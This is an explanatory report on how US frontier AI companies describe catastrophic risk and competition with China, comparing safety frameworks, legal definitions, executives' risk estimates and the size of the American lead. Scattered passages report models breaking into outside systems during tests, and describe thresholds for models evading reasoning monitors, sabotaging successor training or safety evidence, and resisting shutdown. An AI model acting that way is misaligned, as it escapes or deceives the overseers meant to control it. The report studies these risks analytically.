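# How frontier AI companies talk about catastrophic risk and competition with China

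## The companies and where they speak

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are five in the United States, and several Chinese developers are some months behind them. For years the leaders of the American labs have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, which is a reason for care, and that the United States must stay ahead of China in building it, which is a reason for speed. The same people often make both claims. Dario Amodei, who runs the American lab Anthropic, made both in one paragraph of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the industry has to slow down enough to steer safely, but that nobody should stop, because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

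### The speakers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Greg Brockman its president, and a nonprofit foundation backs the business. In December 2026, OpenAI was still private and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing the next year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and went public in late 2026 after selling $81 billion of shares. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained. Amodei writes long essays under his own name, so Anthropic has published far more on catastrophe and China than any other company. The amount of text makes Anthropic the easiest company to quote and to catch in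 a contradiction, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic's worries compare with those of quieter rivals.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds models under Mark Zuckerberg, who argues for giving as many people as possible access to powerful AI. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX and also goes by the name SpaceXAI. Its competitor Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Musk speaks mostly in short posts, which leave little to analyse.

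Two more American companies have a stake in the argument. Microsoft rents computing infrastructure to Anthropic and also competes with it through its own models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* listed this arrangement among Anthropic's business risks. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, designs the chips on which most of the industry trains its models. *Export controls*, the American government's limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China, prevent Nvidia from freely selling its best processors there. Chinese developers have got round this by renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting too.

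Among the main Chinese developers, Alibaba is a technology giant with an AI division, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are startups that are small by American standards. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones at a claimed training cost of $6 million. It is now moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and Zhipu makes the GLM models.

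Most of these developers release their best models as *open weights*, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model. A hospital could retrain one on its own records without sending patient files to the developer. A criminal could also strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw the downloaded copy.

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another to gain some of its abilities at lower cost. For example, a developer might put a million programming questions to Claude and train its own model on the answers. Tom's Hardware noted that several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came this way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses the term "drafting", which in cycling means riding close behind someone to save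 effort, because a company that follows the leader saves effort in many ways, including copying its model's answers and reading its research posts.

English-language readers will mostly hear people other than the heads of the four Chinese companies speaking for China. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in autumn 2026, the best-reported replies came from state media and senior figures in Chinese research institutes. One of those figures was Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He answered that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. His remark is evidence of views in Chinese policy circles, but only weak evidence of views at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

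### One model, several frames

Framing a fact means presenting it so that a particular conclusion seems to follow. In this debate, a frame defines which danger is at issue, who is causing it, and what people should do about it.

In July 2026, Moonshot showed its new model, Kimi K3, at a conference in Shanghai. The model performed about as well as the leading American models and had open weights, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* called a double shock. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that such advances had left American policy at a crossroads.

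In one account, Kimi K3 is a reason to build AI faster and let nothing get in the way, because otherwise China's authoritarian government will own the most powerful technology in history. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the reasoning in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours: the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

The same model is also a reason to agree on limits. 80,000 Hours argued that whatever worries people about the strongest American system today, they should expect from a Chinese one about six months later. On this view, the capability is dangerous whoever holds it, and American labs are part of the cause because they develop it first and others follow. A six-month lead does not help much, so the remedy has to cover both countries. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs took a similar position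 in late July, when they signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development.

Both descriptions depend on the *lead*, which is how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. If a Chinese model released in October does about as well as an American one released in April, the lead is six months. Sacks and the podcast roughly agree on the size of the lead but draw opposite conclusions from it.

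Company leaders also framed the risk in other ways that month. Huang and Zuckerberg worried that a handful of gatekeepers would control AI, and proposed openness as the remedy. Amodei worried that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them, and he wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation. OpenAI has used more than one frame within a year. In April, Altman (2026) presented the future in *Our principles* as a question of whether a few people will hold power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a safer future as one in which power is spread widely. By November the company was also worried about AI that outgrows human understanding, no matter who owns it.

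*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who believe that the Americans who want to slow AI development and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China.

Identifying how an argument is framed does not show that it is wrong. Sacks may be right that every month counts, and the petitioners may be right that six months makes no difference. But it helps a reader question whether the proposed remedy follows from the danger or whether the speaker wanted it anyway.

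### What each kind of statement commits a company to

An essay or post commits its author to very little unless it contains a promise. Amodei's first *We Must Pace the Frontier*, of September 2026, proposed three steps. Companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to a company's models and training, who could inspect a training run under way without waiting for the company's report. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, since the other two depend on others, and Amodei reported in November that it had started.

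OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, appeared on 30 November 2026 and called for shared standards that would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that the proposal does not settle who would check that a lab keeps to the limits, or what would happen to one that did not. In his second essay, published a few hours earlier, Amodei asked for a law. Democrats were about to take over both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

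Sworn testimony is riskier for the speaker, because lying to Congress is a crime. But the oath covers facts, not future conduct. Altman testified to a Senate committee on 16 May 2023 that he supported licences and tests for powerful models. His testimony put OpenAI's position at the time on record, but did not commit the company to keeping it.

Answers to government consultations deserve more attention than they get. An agency asks everybody the same questions and usually publishes the answers, so readers can compare the companies directly. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, drew partly on such answers to compare OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. All three supported independent audits before release and some coordination between labs on safety. Only OpenAI had backed a global regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea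 from its May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*. Wei and colleagues spent nine working hours on the search and warned that an empty cell in their table means only that they found nothing.

None of the 27 proposals in the table names China. The closest is funding for the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. The table collects requests about governance, so it could easily omit a speech about rivalry with China. It is still a useful baseline for how much the companies' discussion of China has changed since.

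A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company might commit, for example, not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. Of the companies' kinds of statement, this comes closest to a promise about conduct, but a company can rewrite its own framework. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu.

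A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, the S-1, and investors can sue over material falsehoods and omissions in it. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages on risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The page count proves less than it seems to, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers also have good reason to add risks to the list if they fear a lawsuit.

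Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought the risk disclosures in Anthropic's S-1 were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the document tame, with the danger to humanity mentioned briefly and played down. They can both be right, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, was comparing the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

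### Other terms

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control, though each company sets its own threshold. Such harm would include a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, but not bad legal advice from a chatbot.

*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Those models acted against their developers' intentions, but people stopped them. The term would have fully applied if the models had copied themselves to machines that nobody could find.

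*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. An example would be a model that designs, trains and tests its own successor while staff read summaries. CBS News reports that no system can do that yet. Anthropic is already part of the way there. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research.

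*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, Amodei's proposed law would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Delaying the release of a finished model is not pacing, as ChinaTalk noted, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what already exists. If people can already use a free model to learn how to break into a certain kind of server, a second model that is equally useful for this adds almost no risk. Every developer can make this argument by pointing to other developers' models, which is one reason to be careful with it.

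*Preemption* is when a federal law stops the states from making their own rules on the same matter. For example, Congress could pass a law on frontier AI that cancels California's reporting requirements for AI developers. A company may want preemption because it prefers one set of rules to fifty, or because it wants weak rules, and the request looks the same in either case.

### Dated statements, 2018 to November 2026

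Positions in this field change quickly. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws and chip controls Anthropic had been campaigning for were no longer enough. The table summarizes each statement in a clause. The July 2026 entries are based on Axios, and the account of support for Amodei in September comes from Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

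| Date | Speaker | Kind | In one clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Charter | Promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to building general AI first, and to help it |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman | Sworn testimony | Supports licences and tests for powerful models |
| May 2023 | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and others | Joint statement | Ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
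| May 2024 | Sixteen developers, Zhipu and xAI among them | Voluntary commitment | Promises published safety frameworks |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Consultation answer | Asks the White House for preemption and cites competition with China |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Essay | Calls transparency laws and export controls insufficient |
| 14 July 2026 | Hassabis | Post | Proposes an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight |
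| 24 July 2026 | Huang, with Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI | Open letter | Defends open weights as a source of American leadership |
| 28 July 2026 | Zuckerberg | Post | Presents wide access to AI as a safeguard against control by a few |
| September 2026 | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Essay | Calls for pacing, within the limits of the lead over China |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Share-offering document | Warns investors of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity |
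| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Essay | Sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | Essay | Proposes shared limits on how far AI may outrun people |

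## What the companies mean by catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023 declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), as well as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and two co-founders of xAI. Chinese academics also signed, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

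*Statement on AI Extinction*, the post announcing the one-sentence statement, pointed out that Meta's executives did not sign it. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, had not signed. LeCun had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as had the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon on the list either.

The sentence was easy to sign because it committed signatories to little. An open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and Altman had criticized it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement did not call for a pause, as Fortune (2023) observed. It also did not explain how AI might kill everyone. A signature is therefore good evidence that a leader took extinction seriously in 2023, but it does not show what they thought would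 cause it or what they would give up to prevent it.

### Four dangers in one phrase

People who warn of an AI catastrophe may mean any of four dangers. The first is misuse by individuals, such as a student who follows a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The second is loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. The third is a seizure of power, where the danger comes from an owner whose model does exactly what they want. A government, for instance, could have a model read every citizen's messages and pick out the dissidents. The fourth is economic disruption, which could happen even if nobody meant harm and the model worked properly, because a model that does office work well and cheaply could put millions of people out of work.

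A remedy for one of these risks can make another worse. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, the student has a harder time getting help with the virus, but control over the technology stays with a few firms. If engineers make models perfectly obedient, they reduce the risk of losing control of them, but a dictator can use those models to police the population more effectively. Two executives who sincerely say they worry about catastrophe can therefore want opposite policies.

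Amodei gave the fullest list in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked what a national security adviser should fear if a country of geniuses suddenly appeared in a data centre, and named five risks: AI systems with dangerous aims of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. Indirect effects are the consequences of very fast progress itself, such as upheavals in biology or people relying on AI so heavily that they stop running their own lives.

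In his essay, Amodei put the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that might seize power, but he also listed democracies, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. The essay is therefore hard to summarize as a warning about either China or rogue machines, though a reader could quote it selectively to support either summary.

### The definitions in the law and the frameworks

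The best-known legal definition comes from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

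OpenAI uses two definitions. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm in a footnote as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition.

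OpenAI says it set the higher bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but when OpenAI refers to "severe harm", readers need to check which document's definition applies, because the dollar figures differ by a factor of a few hundred.

The higher figure may not last. OpenAI released the current version of its main policy on 15 April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). On 18 August 2026, after one of its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced a rewrite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had concluded that the text, which dates mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 version to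 classify the company's new model.

Anthropic does not define catastrophic risk with a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to a footnote, separate compliance documents cover California's definition. Anthropic comes closest to a figure in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions.

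If a definition uses a number, outsiders can check whether the company has applied it, but the definition may not cover a disaster that kills nobody and destroys no property. Anthropic can use a phrase like "fundamental destabilization" to cover disasters that nobody has thought of yet, but it also decides what counts.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the most convenient comparison of the other American companies' policies. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the table uses the policy versions METR examined in December 2025. Some of those entries may be out of date, since such policies can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

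| Document | Version | Scale of harm | Dangers covered | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, escape from control | Yes |
| OpenAI, main policy | April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Only through self-improvement |
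| OpenAI, legal framework | May 2026 | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Existential threats, destabilized global systems | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Yes, as sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "Severe harm" | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment | Yes, as misalignment |
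| Meta | February 2025 | A "catastrophic outcome" | Cyber, chemical and biological | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Capability levels from low to critical | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Partly, as autonomy |
| xAI | August 2025 | Scores on tests | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes |

No Chinese developer appears among the twelve companies whose policies METR listed, not even Zhipu, which had promised one at Seoul.

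Even the companies that include loss of control look for different signs of it. OpenAI's legal framework sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the second tier if it can carry out long projects about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection, even by people monitoring its written reasoning. At the third tier, the model outperforms the best experts, and people monitoring it can no longer rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

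Anthropic asks whether a model that people rely on heavily could sabotage their work in a way that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, it worries most about models used inside AI companies. Without escaping, such a model could tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns recursive self-improvement and can be reached in two ways. Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, probably because of the automation. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power, three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Progress would have doubled in speed if a single year brought the gain of two normal years, which is 81-fold.

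The lists also change for reasons largely unrelated to new evidence of danger. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its main policy. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included manipulation in the legal framework because the European Union's code of practice requires developers to consider it. OpenAI still has no settled tiers for manipulation, and argues that monitoring for influence campaigns after release works better than testing a model beforehand.

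### A $200 billion cyberattack and a permanent government

Companies use their safety frameworks to look for dangerous abilities before a disaster happens. Applying the frameworks to an imagined disaster therefore means asking whether a company would have been looking for the ability that made the disaster possible.

OpenAI's main policy barely covers a cyberattack that costs $200 billion and kills nobody, since $200 billion is about the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. OpenAI's legal framework covers the attack easily. Cyber is one of the main policy's three categories, and on 1 September 2026, OpenAI put its Astra model at the highest cyber level because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

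Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta also had cyber categories when METR compared them. Meta, however, built the marginal-risk argument into its definition. Its thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" the attack, so Meta's model would not count as critical if criminals could have done the same with a rival's.

California's law might not cover this attack, even though the $200 billion in losses far exceeds its $1 billion threshold. The law would apply if an AI agent planned and carried out the attack by itself, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step, because a human was supervising. Lawyers could also argue about how much of the $200 billion was damage to property, since lost business is often the largest loss from a cyberattack.

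Of the six companies' policies, Anthropic's is the least likely to cover a cyberattack that causes $200 billion in losses spread over thousands of firms. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, not cyberattacks. Losses like these would hardly destabilize global systems, though the attack might if it also stopped payments across a continent for a month. Anthropic does other work on cybersecurity and must comply with SB 53 whatever its policy covers, so this gap in one document doesn't prove that the company ignores the danger.

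Suppose a government uses AI to make its rule permanent. Its models read all private messages, predict who will organize a protest, and run police drones that never refuse an order. Nobody dies in any single incident, and no property is destroyed. SB 53 does not apply, and it exempts lawful activity of the US federal government in any case. This is also not severe harm under OpenAI's main policy, which limits the term to deaths, grave injuries or economic damage.

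If a government used drones, surveillance and a flood of fake citizens praising its leader, OpenAI's legal framework and Google DeepMind's policy would cover only the fake citizens. Both include manipulation, and OpenAI's description includes using models to interfere in elections or undermine democratic processes. Meta's and Microsoft's categories would cover none of these uses, and xAI's heading of malicious use would cover them only if read broadly.

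Anthropic comes closest to treating tyranny as a catastrophic risk. Philosophers who write about existential risk generally count a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so "existential threats" in the plain sense could include one, though perhaps not one confined to a single country. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". At that level, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make it hard for insiders, "up to and including the company’s CEO", to get round the rules on using its models, which is a safeguard against a company seizing power. But the threshold measures how fast AI can do research, so a government could tighten its control using models already on sale without triggering it.

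The companies' frameworks barely address permanent dictatorship, and there is a decent reason for this gap. Testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen and judge the answer, but they can't test a model to find out who will own it in five years. The abilities a tyrant needs, such as summarizing messages and following orders, are also ones that ordinary customers pay for. Still, a permanent dictatorship is usually the catastrophe American executives have in mind when they explain why China must not lead in AI.

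No company in the table has a threshold for economic disruption either. If four million people lost jobs paying $60,000 a year to AI, their lost wages would total $240 billion a year, more than the cost of the cyberattack.

### What each company stresses

Frameworks show what a company tests for. Its leaders' speeches and essays often have a different emphasis.

Amodei talks about all four dangers, including the economic one. In May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. OpenAI's emphasis moved during 2026 from concentrated power towards loss of control. On 30 November, Altman wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The accompanying essay argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control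 Question* (2026).

The November version of losing control is broader than the one in OpenAI's legal framework, where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. In the November version, the model might obey every instruction, and people would still formally be in charge, but they would understand too little of what it was doing to give sensible instructions.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which divided the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that come from many people and systems interacting, without any one of them being at fault. The paper concentrated on misuse and misalignment, which engineers can do the most to reduce, and mostly left aside the politics of who holds power.

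Microsoft has said less about catastrophe than the three labs whose chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Mustafa Suleyman signed it as head of the start-up Inflection and later took charge of Microsoft's own AI models. In November 2025 he set out a goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and under human control. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has talked about human extinction for more than a decade, mostly in interviews and posts.

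Meta has been the most sceptical about catastrophic risk. In 2017, Zuckerberg called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he divided the dangers into unintentional and intentional harm, and put most science-fiction catastrophes in the unintentional group. He argued that open models are less likely to cause unintentional harm because many people can inspect them. He relied on large institutions having more computing power than criminals to protect against intentional harm. A year later he was less sceptical, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

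LeCun went much further than Zuckerberg. In June 2023, he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued mainly that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He compared regulating language models as a threat to humanity to regulating jet aircraft before anyone had invented them. In his view, humans wish to dominate because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers choose an AI system's goals.

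LeCun's argument about planning is weaker than it was in 2023, because OpenAI now has a model it believes can break into well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. He could fairly reply that skill at hacking is not general intelligence. His point about domination is a good answer to the fear that robots will resent people, but it doesn't address the argument that most worried researchers make. They argue that a system whose only goal is to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task when it is off. Engineers also do not choose a model's aims directly, but train the model and then test the result.

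LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and the company's policy never reflected only his views. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level if the company cannot reduce the risk. This promise suggests that Meta did not consider the whole subject ridiculous.

### The probabilities leaders have stated

Interviewers often ask AI executives for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei has answered most often. In October 2023, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025, at an Axios event, he gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, a hostile article, repeats the 25 per cent figure and quotes him as saying "I really hate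 that term" about p(doom).

Musk said in March 2024 that AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton on the odds, "about 10% or 20% or something like that". In July 2025, Hassabis refused to give a number because it would suggest a precision that nobody has, but called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". In January 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" without giving its odds.

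Comparing these numbers does not show who is most worried, because they measure different things. Musk was talking about the end of humanity. Amodei's 2023 range also included people, organizations and states misusing AI, and a world can go really, really badly with everyone still alive. Suppose two executives agree that there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a separate 20 per cent chance of a lasting dictatorship. If one is asked about extinction and the other about things going badly, they will answer 5 per cent and 25 per cent, even though they agree about both risks.

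The speakers also rarely give a date, though a 20 per cent chance of disaster by 2030 is much more alarming than the same chance by 2100. Nor do they usually say what they assume everyone else will do. Amodei might give a lower figure if he assumed the laws he wants would pass, and a higher one if he assumed every company would race ahead. Someone who expects governments to act in time can give a lower figure than a colleague who thinks AI is equally dangerous but has less faith in governments.

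None of these leaders has published a calculation behind his figure. Amodei went from a range of 10 to 25 per cent to a flat 25 over two years, which might mean that he had become more worried, or only that he was answering a different question.

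## What the race with China is, and how large the American lead is

People use "race", like "p(doom)", to mean different things. When American executives say the United States has to win the AI race with China, they may mean any of four contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

### Four contests

The most ambitious version of the race is to be first to build AI that outperforms people at most work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence, which would outperform everyone at almost everything. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim for superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that coming first matters because recursive self-improvement would keep widening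 the gap, so a lead of a few months could become permanent.

The contest to have the best model at a given date has no set end, and a company that leads in July can fall behind in August. Amodei meant this contest when he wrote in January 2025 that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

Other speakers measure the race by adoption. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that the winner would mostly depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. By that measure, a cheap model that is good enough for a bank in Nairobi can beat a more capable one that the bank can't afford.

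The last contest is military. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a lead in AI would enable projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones.

In the same essay, he had measured the lead in terms of AI models, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objected to inferring a lead in drones from a lead in models. He argued that a higher benchmark score isn't enough to produce aircraft, because somebody still has to find the minerals, run the factories and train the military units. He accepted that a specific gap could be dangerous, for example if American systems could not detect Chinese cyberattacks on American weapons.

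Amodei could reply that very capable AI would speed up the factories too. But his argument would then rest on something close to the dominance doctrine, and a lead on today's benchmarks is not enough to support it. In October 2026, NDTV reported President Trump's version, "whoever wins AI, wins". It fits all four contests, which is probably part of its appeal.

### What DeepSeek changed

In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss in American stock-market history, according to 80,000 Hours.

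The shock came partly from a misunderstanding about cost. DeepSeek's claimed $6 million covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, and left out earlier research and experiments. But the companies started to talk about the lead differently. On 31 January, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep making better models but with a smaller lead than in previous years. In March, OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

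Others were less impressed. Amodei argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the expected cost given how fast prices were falling. Hassabis said it was probably the best work he had seen from China, but he thought the hype was exaggerated because DeepSeek had used known techniques. Zuckerberg told investors that the world would settle on one open-source standard and that it should be American.

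The companies cited the narrow lead as a reason for Washington to act, and each asked for something it already wanted. OpenAI asked for preemption, Anthropic for stronger export controls, and Meta for support for open models. They may all have been sincere, but R1 alone could hardly have justified all three requests.

### The lead in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

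The size of the gap in months depends on how it is measured. R1 scored about 139 on the index in January 2025. The nearest leading American models were OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored about 137 in September 2024, and o1, which scored about 143 that December. R1 was therefore four months behind if compared with o1-mini, which it had just passed, but only one month behind if compared with o1, which it had not yet reached. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw smooth trend lines through both countries' models and measure the distance between the lines, which avoids having to pick a model.

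Epoch AI also tracks how far open models lag behind closed ones. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but this is not a comparison between countries. Epoch put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on the index. Eight points is also roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. The same gap can represent four months or eight because progress is uneven. An open model may match what the best closed model could do four months ago and still be eight points behind, if closed models have just improved by an unusually large amount.

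The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has a stake in the results, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it publishes its scores and methods, so other researchers can check them. It downloads the Chinese models, runs them on its own servers, and estimates each model's ability from which tasks the model solves and how hard those tasks are.

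In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's general ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

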